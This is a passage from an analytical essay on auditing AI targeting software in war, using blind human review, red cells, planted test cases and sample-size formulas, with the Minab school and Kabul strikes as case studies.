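Commanders may leave analysts only the easy or old targets. If analysts searched only for what remained after the machine's targets had gone to other staff, the two lists could not overlap and comparing them would be meaningless. Analysts might instead fill their list with barracks and airfields that have been in the database for years, which will also be in the machine's data. If 80 of their 200 real targets are old sites, of which the machine lists 76, and the other 120 are new, of which it lists 52, the machine still lists 64 per cent overall but only 43 per cent of the new targets. The office can prevent the first problem by drawing the district at random before the machine's list exists, and it can expose the second by reporting old and new targets separately.

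Another objection is that the machine will already have shaped what the analysts see. As with blind review, the office cannot undo the machine's influence on what the force filmed, but it can estimate the effect if analysts record where each lead came from. For example, 50 of their 200 targets might have begun with film that the machine had prompted. If the machine's list includes all 50 of those and 78 of the other 150, its sensitivity is 64 per cent across all 200 targets and 52 per cent with the 50 excluded. The true sensitivity is probably between those two figures, because the analysts would have found some of the 50 without the machine's help.

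Analysts may also lose the skill of starting a case. An analyst who mostly approves nominations, like the artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept", gets little practice at it. Many staffs have little practice at striking any targets. Most combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each region or field, have not recently carried out strikes, according to a review by the Pentagon's inspector general (Department of Defense OIG, 2026).

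Lost skill would not bias the estimate if it affected all targets equally. Analysts who found 100 targets instead of 200, with 64 of them on the machine's list, would still put its sensitivity at 64 per cent. But analysts may lose their skill at finding hard targets first. In the table of easy and hard targets, suppose they still find the 150 easy targets but no longer find any of the hard ones. The machine has listed 144 of those 150, so its estimated sensitivity rises from 80 to 96 per cent, even though it still misses more than a third of all targets.

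Regular searches would give analysts practice, although a few districts a year may not be enough to maintain their skill. The office can watch for a decline by keeping its records by type of target. The machine's list includes 80 hard targets, of which the analysts originally found 16. If they now find none, the office will notice and can stop using the analysts' list to judge the machine on hard targets.

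### What a red cell does

The analysts search a whole district, while a red cell usually works on one site. It can redevelop the target or argue against it.

A red cell would receive only a date and the coordinates of the warehouse with vehicles hidden beside it, and would rebuild the case from raw sources. Unlike a blind reviewer with a rebuilt file, who judges material that someone else has collected, the red cell can follow a lead to another building, have an intercepted call translated or ask for a new image. It then produces its own target folder or concludes that there is no target. This takes longer than a review, but it also tests whether the evidence would lead a new team to the same conclusion.

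To argue that the warehouse is civilian, the red cell reads the existing case and looks for the best alternative explanation. The vehicles might belong to a haulage firm that covers them against the sun. The red cell looks for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations, such as a business registration or a regular morning departure for the vegetable market. If it finds some, it may prevent an unlawful attack, but if it searches hard and finds nothing, the commander has somewhat better grounds for the attack.

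False assumptions are common enough to justify this kind of work. The research organisation CNA (2024) analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from two decades of military operations and identified four types of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and failure to explore ways of reducing the harm. A red cell could help with at least the second and third if it has information that the targeting unit lacks or has not considered.

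### The Pentagon's 2022 plan

American policy briefly called for red teams in targeting across the armed forces. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) set 11 objectives, and the fifth was to reduce the misidentification of targets, including misidentification that results from confirmation bias. Three of the actions under it concerned red teams, all for the 2023 fiscal year:

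- Combatant commands were to develop red-team policies and procedures for combating cognitive bias throughout the targeting process.
- The Joint Staff was to adopt a definition of a red team as an independent group of trained members who explore alternatives from the perspective of adversaries, the civilian environment and others. Such a team could also serve as a "devil's advocate".
- The Army was to establish a school as the department's main organisation for training red teams.

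These actions were meant to correct bias in people. They did not require a red team to work without seeing the existing case, examine a random sample or measure software's error rate. A force that carried them out in full would have had people with the right training for a reserve, but it would not have created the reserve itself.

The armed forces carried out part of this. According to the Department of Defense OIG, the Army reopened its red-team school and held the first course from August to October 2023. Combatant commands ran red-team training and issued policies. The Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most sensitive American raids, developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. But the definition the inspectors quote from joint intelligence doctrine is narrower than the plan's. It describes an "ad hoc" group that considers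 adversaries' perspective, and it does not mention trained members or the civilian environment.

In February 2025 the inspectors rated the objective on misidentification as partially complete. That month the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported the programme. The Secretary of Defense had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but Army officials told the inspectors that they had already halted all of the programme's activities, including funding for red-team instructors. The Joint Staff, however, said that the Army's training command had dropped the course because it fell below a funding threshold. It said it was exploring other ways to provide the training with a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany. By July 2025 the inspectors considered the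 objective at risk.

ProPublica's *The US Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) reports that about 200 people had worked on the civilian harm mission, and that former personnel estimate around 90 per cent of it is gone. Most commands have no more than one adviser left. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, cut its team from ten people to one and later refilled "a handful" of the positions for the war on Iran. The 90 per cent estimate is unofficial and covers the whole mission, not just red teams. The inspectors' account of lost staff, leaders and funding is consistent with a large reduction.

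The Pentagon disputes that it has fallen short of the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied to the inspectors in December 2025 that the centre still had dedicated full-time staff, and rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. He expected a review of the related policy to finish by the end of 2026.

Critics of the programme told ProPublica that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders slower to adapt their operations. Finkelstein and Kittrie (2025), in *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, accept that the guidance could restrict soldiers too much if commanders misunderstood or misapplied it. But they argue for keeping a refocused programme, because an attack on the wrong target wastes a weapon and leaves the right target untouched. Joint Staff and command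 officials made a similar point to the inspectors. Even a force that cares only about military effectiveness therefore seems to have a good reason to want red cells, though this does not determine how many targets a red cell should examine when time is short.

A red cell would have needed to look beyond American intelligence maps to make a difference before the bombing of the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. The school was reportedly missing from those maps, but other maps had marked it since at least 2013, according to visual investigations cited by ProPublica. A red cell that consulted other maps would have had a good chance of noticing the discrepancy. Former members of the civilian harm mission believe they could have helped by mapping civilian life and updating the list of protected sites, but nobody can know whether they would have checked this building in time.

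### Separate estimates before the Abbottabad raid

Before American special forces raided a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011, officials disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden lived there. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, writes that the leader of the CIA team was 95 per cent certain, that most people said about 80 per cent and that some went as low as 40. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), attributed an estimate of about 40 per cent to Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center. CIA director Leon Panetta put it at 60 to 80 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Osama bin Laden's Death*.

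President Obama learned from the spread of estimates that the identification was uncertain and that the person leading the search was among the most confident. That person may have been confident because they had grown attached to a case they had built, or because they knew more about it than anyone else. The estimates alone do not show which explanation is right.

Obama found the discussion confusing and decided to treat the question as a coin flip. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, told WUSF (2014) that this implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest estimates, which he considered the least credible. He would have given the president a weighted average and said how confident people were in it. A simple average of 40, 60, 80 and 95, for example, is about 69 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of probabilities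 can always be condensed into a single estimate, and that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far new information might move that estimate. An office that received conflicting verdicts from a targeting unit and a red cell could likewise combine them into one estimate instead of falling back on 50 per cent. Before sending a drone, it could also ask both teams whether one more image would change their minds.

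Several estimates also deserve more weight when they rest on separate evidence. Suppose two teams each start at 50 per cent and end at 60. If they used unrelated evidence, each team's evidence multiplied the odds by 1.5, so the combined odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. If they read the same file, the combined estimate stays near 60. The officials who debated Abbottabad may have disagreed mainly about how to interpret the same surveillance. If so, averaging their views would even out differences in judgment without adding information about the compound.

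Bin Laden was there, but that outcome is only a weak guide to who had judged the evidence best. An estimate of 95 per cent did better than one of 40 per cent, but the outcome was only about 2.4 times as likely under the first as under the second ($0.95/0.40$), and luck could easily account for the difference. There would be much better evidence of good calibration if the same team leader had been 95 per cent certain about each of 20 compounds and right about 19. A reserve would need a series like this to assess either a red cell or the machine.

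Abbottabad is also weaker evidence for red cells than it may seem. When Panetta said that officials had "red-teamed that issue to death", he was referring to whether Pakistan's military would discover the raid in time to intervene. John Brennan, then the president's homeland security adviser, recalled in the Miller Center's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid* that he and the CIA had "intellectually challenged" the case for the identification, but also that they had lived with it for a long time. People who have worked on a case for months can sincerely question it, but they no longer see it as a newcomer would.

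The people in these meetings used numbers to express their certainty. The 2022 plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that staff use for it, because a red cell's "high confidence" is hard to compare with a targeting unit's if the two mean different things by it. The Department of Defense OIG found that the Joint Staff had spread common terms through its doctrine, which is advisory, but had not set how confident commanders must be before they identify a target as hostile. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had not required this.

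### When a red cell is a fair benchmark

A red cell's instructions largely determine whether its verdicts can measure the machine's errors. A team with neutral instructions has to find out what is at a location. If the office also chooses the sites and hides the machine's answer, as it would for blind review, the red cell's verdicts are as fair a test as a blind reviewer's, and may be a better one because the red cell can gather more evidence.

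When a red cell is told to argue that every target is civilian, its objections don't measure the machine's error rate. In the earlier example, 80 of the machine's 400 nominations were wrong. An energetic red cell might raise a serious objection to 76 of those, and also to 96 of the 320 real targets. An office that counted all 172 objections as machine errors would report an error rate of 43 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent.

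The objections are still useful as leads. If adjudicators settled all 172 correctly, they would confirm 76 errors, a rate of 19 per cent. This is closer to the true rate than the 16 per cent the office found by adjudicating the blind reviewers' rejections, but it would take 172 adjudications instead of 96. Adjudicators who hear a skilful argument for only one side may also accept it too often. If they upheld a quarter of the 96 mistaken objections, they would count 100 errors, or 25 per cent.

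The office could reduce this bias by tossing a coin for each site to decide whether the red cell argues that the object is civilian or that it is a lawful target, while a second team argues the opposite. Including sites that the machine did not nominate would also test whether the machine had missed targets. However, a team ordered to find a target in an ordinary street may persuade itself that it has found one. The office would have to keep such arguments out of the live target database until an adjudicator had settled them.

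Incentives can bias a red cell even when its instructions are neutral. Members who earn praise for overturning nominations will probably overturn too many, while those who expect to return to the targeting unit in six months may overturn too few. An office can check for both biases by planting test cases with known answers.

A force that can staff only one red cell could use it in both ways if it kept them in the right order. The team would first redevelop a random sample of sites without seeing the existing case for each. Once the office had sealed the team's verdicts, the team would read the cases and argue against them. The office would use the sealed verdicts to estimate the machine's error rate, and the commander would receive the arguments before deciding whether to attack.

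## Are human decisions good enough to serve as a benchmark?

People misidentify targets too. When an analyst labels a building a bakery and the machine labels it a weapons store, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. A critic of the reserve could also argue that a force buys targeting software because it expects the software to outperform its analysts, so it makes little sense to judge the software by their decisions.

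This objection gets stronger as the machine gets better. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of the machine's nominations were wrong. The blind reviewers rejected 10 per cent of the right nominations and approved 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The next table assumes that the machine improves while the reviewers' error rates stay the same.

| Machine's true error rate | Nominations that reviewers reject | Share of rejections where the machine was wrong |
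|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 67% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% |

If an office counted every rejection as a machine error, it would report an error rate of nearly 11 per cent for a machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. More than nine in ten of those rejections would be mistakes by the reviewers.

Whether people are better than software at a task can change within a few years. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson says that practised drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but Project Maven's early algorithms could not. Microsoft settled for software that labelled only people and vehicles. Manson adds that this early case does not represent today's algorithms, which improved markedly while the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment. A force therefore can't assume that its analysts are still better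 than the software.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry describe an accumulation of small errors in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

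The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show a fence that separated it from the base by 2016, along with new public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. When the Defense Intelligence Agency passed its data to Central Command, the building still had a military label, and officers used the data to create the strike coordinates.

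Officers should check old data of this kind against recent satellite images. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, and that the images a targeter receives are only a starting point.

Staff then entered the site into Maven with its old label, and Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day. Some of them expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. But *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and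 that officials ignored them for "expediency". It is not clear how to reconcile the two accounts.

The planners who ordered the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and in 2026 some staff seem to have made a similar assumption about a piece of software.

Sources disagree about how much the software contributed to the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. According to the September reporting, however, an AI-enabled system processed the site and recommended it, and officials interviewed by Bloomberg named over-reliance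 on AI among the causes.

Still, the wrong label came from people, and software that compared old images with new ones might have caught it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already found anomalies. In a test of the system, the school would count as a false nomination no matter who supplied the bad label.

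The Pentagon has not published its findings on the school strike in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that its inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October, advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold back the full report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The causes were still undisclosed on 22 November, according to a Russian summary of reporting in The Atlantic (72news.ru, 2026, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*).

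On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission, the latest official body to publish a finding, said it had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The other accounts do not mention this. If this finding is right, a reviewer asked only what the building was would not have tested the intelligence about the commander.

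An analyst who judged the site from the same database entry, but without Maven's recommendation, would probably have approved it. The reserve would then have recorded an agreement, and the school would have counted as a correct nomination unless an adjudicator with better sources happened to check it. An analyst who compared recent satellite images with old ones would have had a good chance of noticing the sports field and the entrances. If the file had included the 2019 remarks, she would have had an explicit warning.

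The case also shows that the rule suggested earlier for rebuilding a file is too narrow. Collecting everything the force holds from within 300 metres over the previous 30 days would have missed the 2019 remarks and the older images that show how the site had changed. For buildings, the rule should also cover older images and analysts' notes from every system, including those not linked to the main database.

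Even a well-designed reserve would probably not have saved this school. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An office that reviewed 50 out of 1,000 would have had a one in 20 chance of including the school. It could have done more good in the years before the war if its reviews had shown that records of fixed sites were often out of date.

### The strike in Kabul

The error in Minab began with a bad record, but in the August 2021 strike in Kabul, which killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, people misread the intelligence they had. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021) reports that a Central Command strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours, based on the intelligence available at the time. The strike came three days after 13 Americans died in an attack at Kabul's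 airport.

Confirmation bias, one of the causes that the Air Force inspector general named, can produce near-certainty from evidence that supports neither side. Suppose that staff think there is an even chance that a driver is planning an attack. They then watch him do ten things, each as likely for an innocent driver as for an attacker, so their estimate should stay at 50 per cent. If they instead treat each one as 1.25 times likelier to come from an attacker, the odds rise to

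$$1.25^{10} \approx 9.3 \text{ to } 1,$$

and they end up about 90 per cent certain. Each misreading is small, and the staff could probably defend any one of them.

A reviewer who joined in the seventh hour and saw the observations without the team's interpretation might have stayed much closer to 50 per cent. Eight hours was long enough to bring one in. But if the original suspicion came from a mistaken report that she also received, she would have started from the same error. Separate data also would not have stopped her from sharing her colleagues' fear of another attack, since she would have been working in the same week for a force that had just lost 13 people.

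The Kabul strike also shows the danger of treating a human decision as the truth. If an algorithm had labelled the aid worker's car harmless that day, a test scored against the strike cell's decision would have counted that correct label as a missed target.

### Fact, law and value

A targeting decision involves several questions, and later evidence can answer only some of them. Voss distinguishes three legal decisions a commander makes: whether something is a military objective, whether an attack would be proportionate, and which precautions to take. Testing a machine instead requires separating questions of fact from questions of law, because the first of these decisions already mixes the two.

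Whether a building is a barracks is a question of fact, and it has a correct answer even if the evidence never turns up. If troops later capture the building, they can see the bunks and question the people who slept there.

Legal classification applies a rule to the facts. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Lawyers would have little to argue about with a bakery that sells bread only to families, but they may disagree about whether a power station that supplies both a radar and a hospital is a military objective, even when they know where the electricity goes.

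Proportionality is a value judgement in which the commander must decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose two commanders agree that attacking a barracks would kill about 40 soldiers and five people in the clinic next door, but one approves the attack and the other refuses. Later evidence could correct their forecast, for example if the attack killed nine people in the clinic, but it couldn't settle how many soldiers are worth a civilian's life.

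Later evidence is also a poor guide to whether a decision was lawful, because lawfulness depends on the information available to the commander at the time. Voss says the commander needs a reasonable level of certainty that the target is a military objective. Experts at an international meeting on proportionality could not agree on a single standard for judging such decisions, though every proposal included some version of "reasonable" or "honest". Later evidence may therefore show that a reasonable decision about a building was wrong, or that a reckless one was right.

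The Minab strike shows that much can remain disputed after the main fact is known. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found that the United States had directed the strike while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. American officials have said that their operations comply with the law of armed conflict. Another satellite image of the playground would not settle the dispute, and although a court could, its ruling would be an authoritative decision rather than a measurement.

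An office that runs a reserve should therefore ask reviewers to answer the three questions separately. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the machine in 40 cases. In 25 she thinks the machine has misidentified the object, in ten she agrees about the object but doubts that it is a military objective, and in five she thinks an attack would kill too many people. The office can look for evidence on the first 25 and count the machine's confirmed mistakes. It should send the other 15 to lawyers and commanders, and report them as disagreements instead of errors. The figures for false nominations in the invented examples rest on the assumption that the law is clear once the facts are known. A real office would need a separate count for cases where it is not.

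### Evidence that arrives afterwards

Breast screening programmes can check a suspected cancer with a biopsy, and they can find some of the cancers that mammogram readers missed by reviewing those diagnosed between screenings. The nearest equivalents in war are damage assessments, inquiries into casualties and captured records.

Staff usually begin with a damage assessment, studying images taken after an attack mainly to judge whether the weapon hit and destroyed its target, not whether officers chose the right one. In Minab the missiles hit the building that officers had marked, so staff who assessed only the damage could have recorded a success. The absence of secondary explosions would have proved little, since military buildings such as barracks and headquarters often contain no explosives.

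Inquiries into casualties come closer to the truth about the target, but they usually start only after someone reports harm. Under the Pentagon's 2022 programme, reports of civilian harm were meant to prompt an assessment or investigation, according to ProPublica.

Inquiries can also be slow. More than 120 days after the Minab strike, the Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting of it, although an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

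Even when everyone agrees that civilians died, counts of the dead can differ. In March, Iranian officials put the death toll in Minab at 175 or more. The town's prosecutor counted 156, and the UN's investigators counted 157. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

The attacker may also deny carrying out the strike. The UN mission concluded that American forces had hit a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day as the school, killing or injuring 22 civilians. Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into the city that day. An office that accepted Central Command's statement would have no strike to assess, while one that accepted the UN report would record an unlawful attack.

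Captured records could be better evidence, because a duty roster lists who worked in a building and was written before anyone had a reason to lie about the strike. But troops have to reach the building, which may take months or never happen, and the people who kept the records may have burned the most useful ones.

An adjudicator would ask for more intelligence to be collected before an attack, which is the closest equivalent to a biopsy. That intelligence would still be less reliable than a biopsy, so the office should review some settled cases again later. If new evidence reversed six of 60 verdicts, for example, readers would have a rough idea of how often the adjudicators were wrong.

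### Measuring with imperfect judges

Imperfect human decisions can still be a useful benchmark if the office knows how often its reviewers are wrong, because it can then correct for their mistakes. Similarly, someone whose bathroom scales always read two kilograms too high can subtract two kilograms to find her weight.

The earlier formula for the approval rate $A$ can be rearranged to give the share of nominations that are right:

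$$p = \frac{A - b}{1 - a - b},$$

where $a$ is the share of right nominations that reviewers wrongly reject and $b$ is the share of wrong ones that they wrongly approve. In the example of blind review, $A$ is 0.76, $a$ is 0.10 and $b$ is 0.20, so $p$ is $0.56/0.70$, or 0.80. The office has found the machine's 20 per cent error rate without treating any reviewer's verdict as the truth.

The formula works even when the reviewers are worse than the machine. For the machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, $A$ is 0.893 and the calculated $p$ is 0.99. But the better the machine is, the more exactly the office has to know its reviewers' error rates. If it believes that $a$ is 0.08 when it is really 0.10, it will estimate the poorer machine's error rate at about 22 per cent instead of 20, a small mistake, but the better machine's at almost 4 per cent instead of 1.

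For a very good machine, the office should rely mainly on adjudication, because an adjudicator looks for evidence about the object itself. If the better machine made 400 nominations, the blind reviewers would reject about 43, and adjudicators would find that the machine was wrong about only three or so of those. They would also need to check a sample of the nominations that everyone had approved, since the school in Minab would probably have been among them.

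### Cases with known answers

The office can measure how often reviewers are wrong by giving them cases whose answers it already knows, as Threat Image Projection does in X-ray screening. A target file is harder to fake than an X-ray image because it may contain photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports that must all agree.

Using real places whose use can be confirmed would avoid much of the forgery. The office could choose buildings that troops have since entered, or barracks and schools in friendly countries, where it can ask the people inside. To reproduce the Minab error, it could copy the file on a school that was once a barracks, leave the old military label on the copy and see whether reviewers notice the playground.

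Suppose the office plants files on 50 known targets and 50 known civilian sites among the real cases. Reviewers wrongly reject five of the targets and wrongly approve ten of the civilian sites, so the office estimates $a$ at 0.10 and $b$ at 0.20. Both estimates are rough. With five mistakes in 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $a$ runs from about 3 to 22 per cent. That uncertainty alone means the machine's error rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 per cent.

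The planted cases also need to resemble the machine's real mistakes. Suppose that 20 of its 80 false nominations come from out-of-date records, and that the reviewers use the same records and approve all 20. They approve 12 of the other 60, as before. The approval rate is now 80 per cent. An office whose planted files contained no out-of-date records would still measure $b$ at 0.20 and calculate that the machine was wrong 14 per cent of the time. If a quarter of its planted civilian files had contained such records, it would have measured $b$ at 0.40 and calculated the correct error rate, 20 per cent. The office could not know the right proportion in advance, so it should report reviewers' results for each type of planted case as well as the average.

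Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted files, which might have overly tidy paperwork or lack the duplicate reports that build up around a real site. If reviewers recognise half of the planted civilian files and answer those correctly, but approve a fifth of the rest, the office will measure $b$ at 0.10 and estimate the machine's error rate at 17.5 per cent instead of 20. Telling reviewers each time whether they caught a planted case, as in X-ray screening, may keep them alert, but it also teaches them what the fakes look like.

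The office can check whether planted files are too easy to spot by asking analysts outside the test to separate an equal mix of planted and real files. If the analysts do much better than chance, the planted files are too obvious. Files based on real places should be harder to spot than invented ones, though an analyst may still recognise a famous building, which is why the school in Minab would no longer work as a planted case.

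The office can also test a copy of the machine on the planted files without a human benchmark. If the copy recommends 30 of 50 schools that have old military labels, it has made 30 mistakes, whatever an analyst would have decided. But this tests the machine only on errors that someone thought to plant. Analysts who judge real sites without seeing the machine's answer may also find errors that nobody had thought of.

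## How large must a reserve be?

An office that only wants the machine's overall error rate needs a few hundred adjudicated cases, however many nominations the machine makes. The office will need thousands if commanders want separate figures for each kind of target, or if developers also want cases for retraining.

### Estimating an error rate

Suppose the office draws $n$ nominations at random and adjudicators settle every one. If the machine's true error rate is $p$, the rate in the sample will fall within a margin $d$ of it about 95 per cent of the time when

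$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95 per cent of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The office doesn't know $p$ in advance, so it has to start from a guess or a small pilot. For an error rate near 10 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points,

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.03^2} \approx 385.$$

If 10 per cent of those cases were errors, the office would report an error rate between 7 and 13 per cent. Narrowing the margin from 3 points to 2 would take about 865 cases, and narrowing it to 1 would take nearly 3,500.

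The formula fails when errors are very rare. If adjudicators find no errors in 300 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the machine were perfect. But a machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 cases without an error about one time in 20 ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The office can claim only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. At the 5,000 targets a day that Katrina Manson reports for Maven, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 50 false nominations a day.

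Noticing that a machine has got worse takes more cases than measuring it once. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the sample-size formula for comparing two groups. Applied to error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two periods, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 0.84 gives the office an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, the office needs about 683 cases in each period. With only 385 in each, it would miss the rise 44 per cent of the time.

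### Why the share falls as volume grows

These formulas do not include the total number of nominations. That total matters only when the sample is a large part of it, in which case fewer cases are needed. The next table gives the number of cases needed to measure an error rate near 10 per cent to within 3 percentage points.

| Nominations in the period | Cases needed | Share of nominations |
|---|---|---|
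| 1,000 | 278 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 370 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 383 | 0.4% |

A force should therefore set its reserve as a number of cases rather than a percentage. If it reserved 5 per cent, it would review 50 of 1,000 nominations, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 5,000 of 100,000, with a margin of less than 1 point. People cannot check every target when a machine nominates thousands a day, but measuring the error rate takes roughly as many cases on a busy front as on a quiet one.

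### What makes the number larger

The error rate could be 10 per cent overall but 3 per cent for tanks and 30 per cent for buildings. If the office wants the same precision for every combination of four target types, three regions and two software versions, it needs about 9,200 cases across 24 groups. If it wants that precision only for each target type, it needs 385 cases per type, or 1,540 in all. Spread evenly over the regions and versions, these cases are also enough to estimate the rate for each region and each version, but not for a single combination such as buildings in one region under one version.

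Each software update makes the earlier results less relevant. If the vendor updates the system every month, the office has a month to collect its cases. It needs fewer cases if it runs the old and new versions on the same stored files. Suppose the old version is wrong on 15 per cent of the sites and the new one on 10 per cent, because the update corrects seven mistakes in every 100 sites and introduces two. By the paired formula that Chen and colleagues give, about 275 shared files would be enough to detect the improvement, compared with 683 for each version if the two were tested on different files. The files have to include sites that neither version nominated, since an update can change which sites the machine nominates.

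Unreliable adjudication also raises the number of cases needed, and it can bias the result. If adjudicators misjudge 5 per cent of both real and false targets, a machine with a 10 per cent error rate will appear to have a 14 per cent error rate, however many cases are used. An office that knows its adjudicators' error rates can correct for them, as it did for blind reviewers, but it needs about 635 cases for the 3-point margin. If it skips adjudication and relies on blind reviewers who wrongly reject 10 per cent of real targets and approve 20 per cent of false ones, it needs about 1,230. Both figures assume that the office knows the error rates exactly.

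Researchers who use one language model to mark another's answers have the same problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the marker's rates of true and false positives into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than measuring one, because a correction that suits the first may not suit the second. A targeting office could make this mistake by keeping its old correction after the machine is updated. Suppose developers remove the obvious mistakes and the machine's error rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but reviewers now approve half of the remaining false nominations, up from a fifth. With the old correction, the office would calculate an error rate of about 6 per cent and overstate the improvement.

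The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. If one out-of-date record causes the machine to mislabel five buildings on the same street, the office learns little more from those five cases than from one. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.25 between cases in the same cluster, the office would need about 770 cases instead of 385.

Estimating how often the machine misses targets requires a separate calculation, based on the number of confirmed targets that analysts find without it. With the 200 in the earlier example, the machine's estimated sensitivity of 64 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 355 confirmed targets. Analysts can't choose how many targets a district contains, so they might have to search several districts.

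### Using a second machine to save human verdicts

An office that can afford only 200 adjudications might ask another AI to check the remaining nominations. Taking the checker's verdicts as the truth would import its mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use such verdicts without trusting them. The checker judges every case, people establish the truth for a small random sample, and the difference between the two in the sample corrects the checker's overall figure:

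$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the checker calls a nomination wrong and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is defined the same way for the adjudicators. The first sum covers the $N$ cases that only the checker has judged, and the second covers the $n$ cases that the adjudicators have also judged.

Suppose the checker calls 14 per cent of 10,000 nominations wrong. In another 400, drawn at random, it calls 60 wrong (15 per cent), while adjudicators find 44 wrong (11 per cent). The checker has overstated the error rate in this sample by 4 points, so the office subtracts 4 from 14 and reports 10 per cent. The correction works even if the checker is badly biased, provided it has not learned from the adjudicated cases.

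Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on the loss of Amazon rainforest between 2000 and 2015. A computer model made predictions from satellite images, and reliable labels came largely from field visits. With the predictions, they needed 21 labelled plots instead of 35 to establish that deforestation had occurred. They also needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

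Chen and colleagues find that a checker reduces the number of human adjudications needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, when it has judged many more cases than people have. A checker that catches 70 per cent of false nominations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct ones has an $R^2$ of about 0.37 when the error rate is 10 per cent. The office would then need about 240 adjudications instead of 385.

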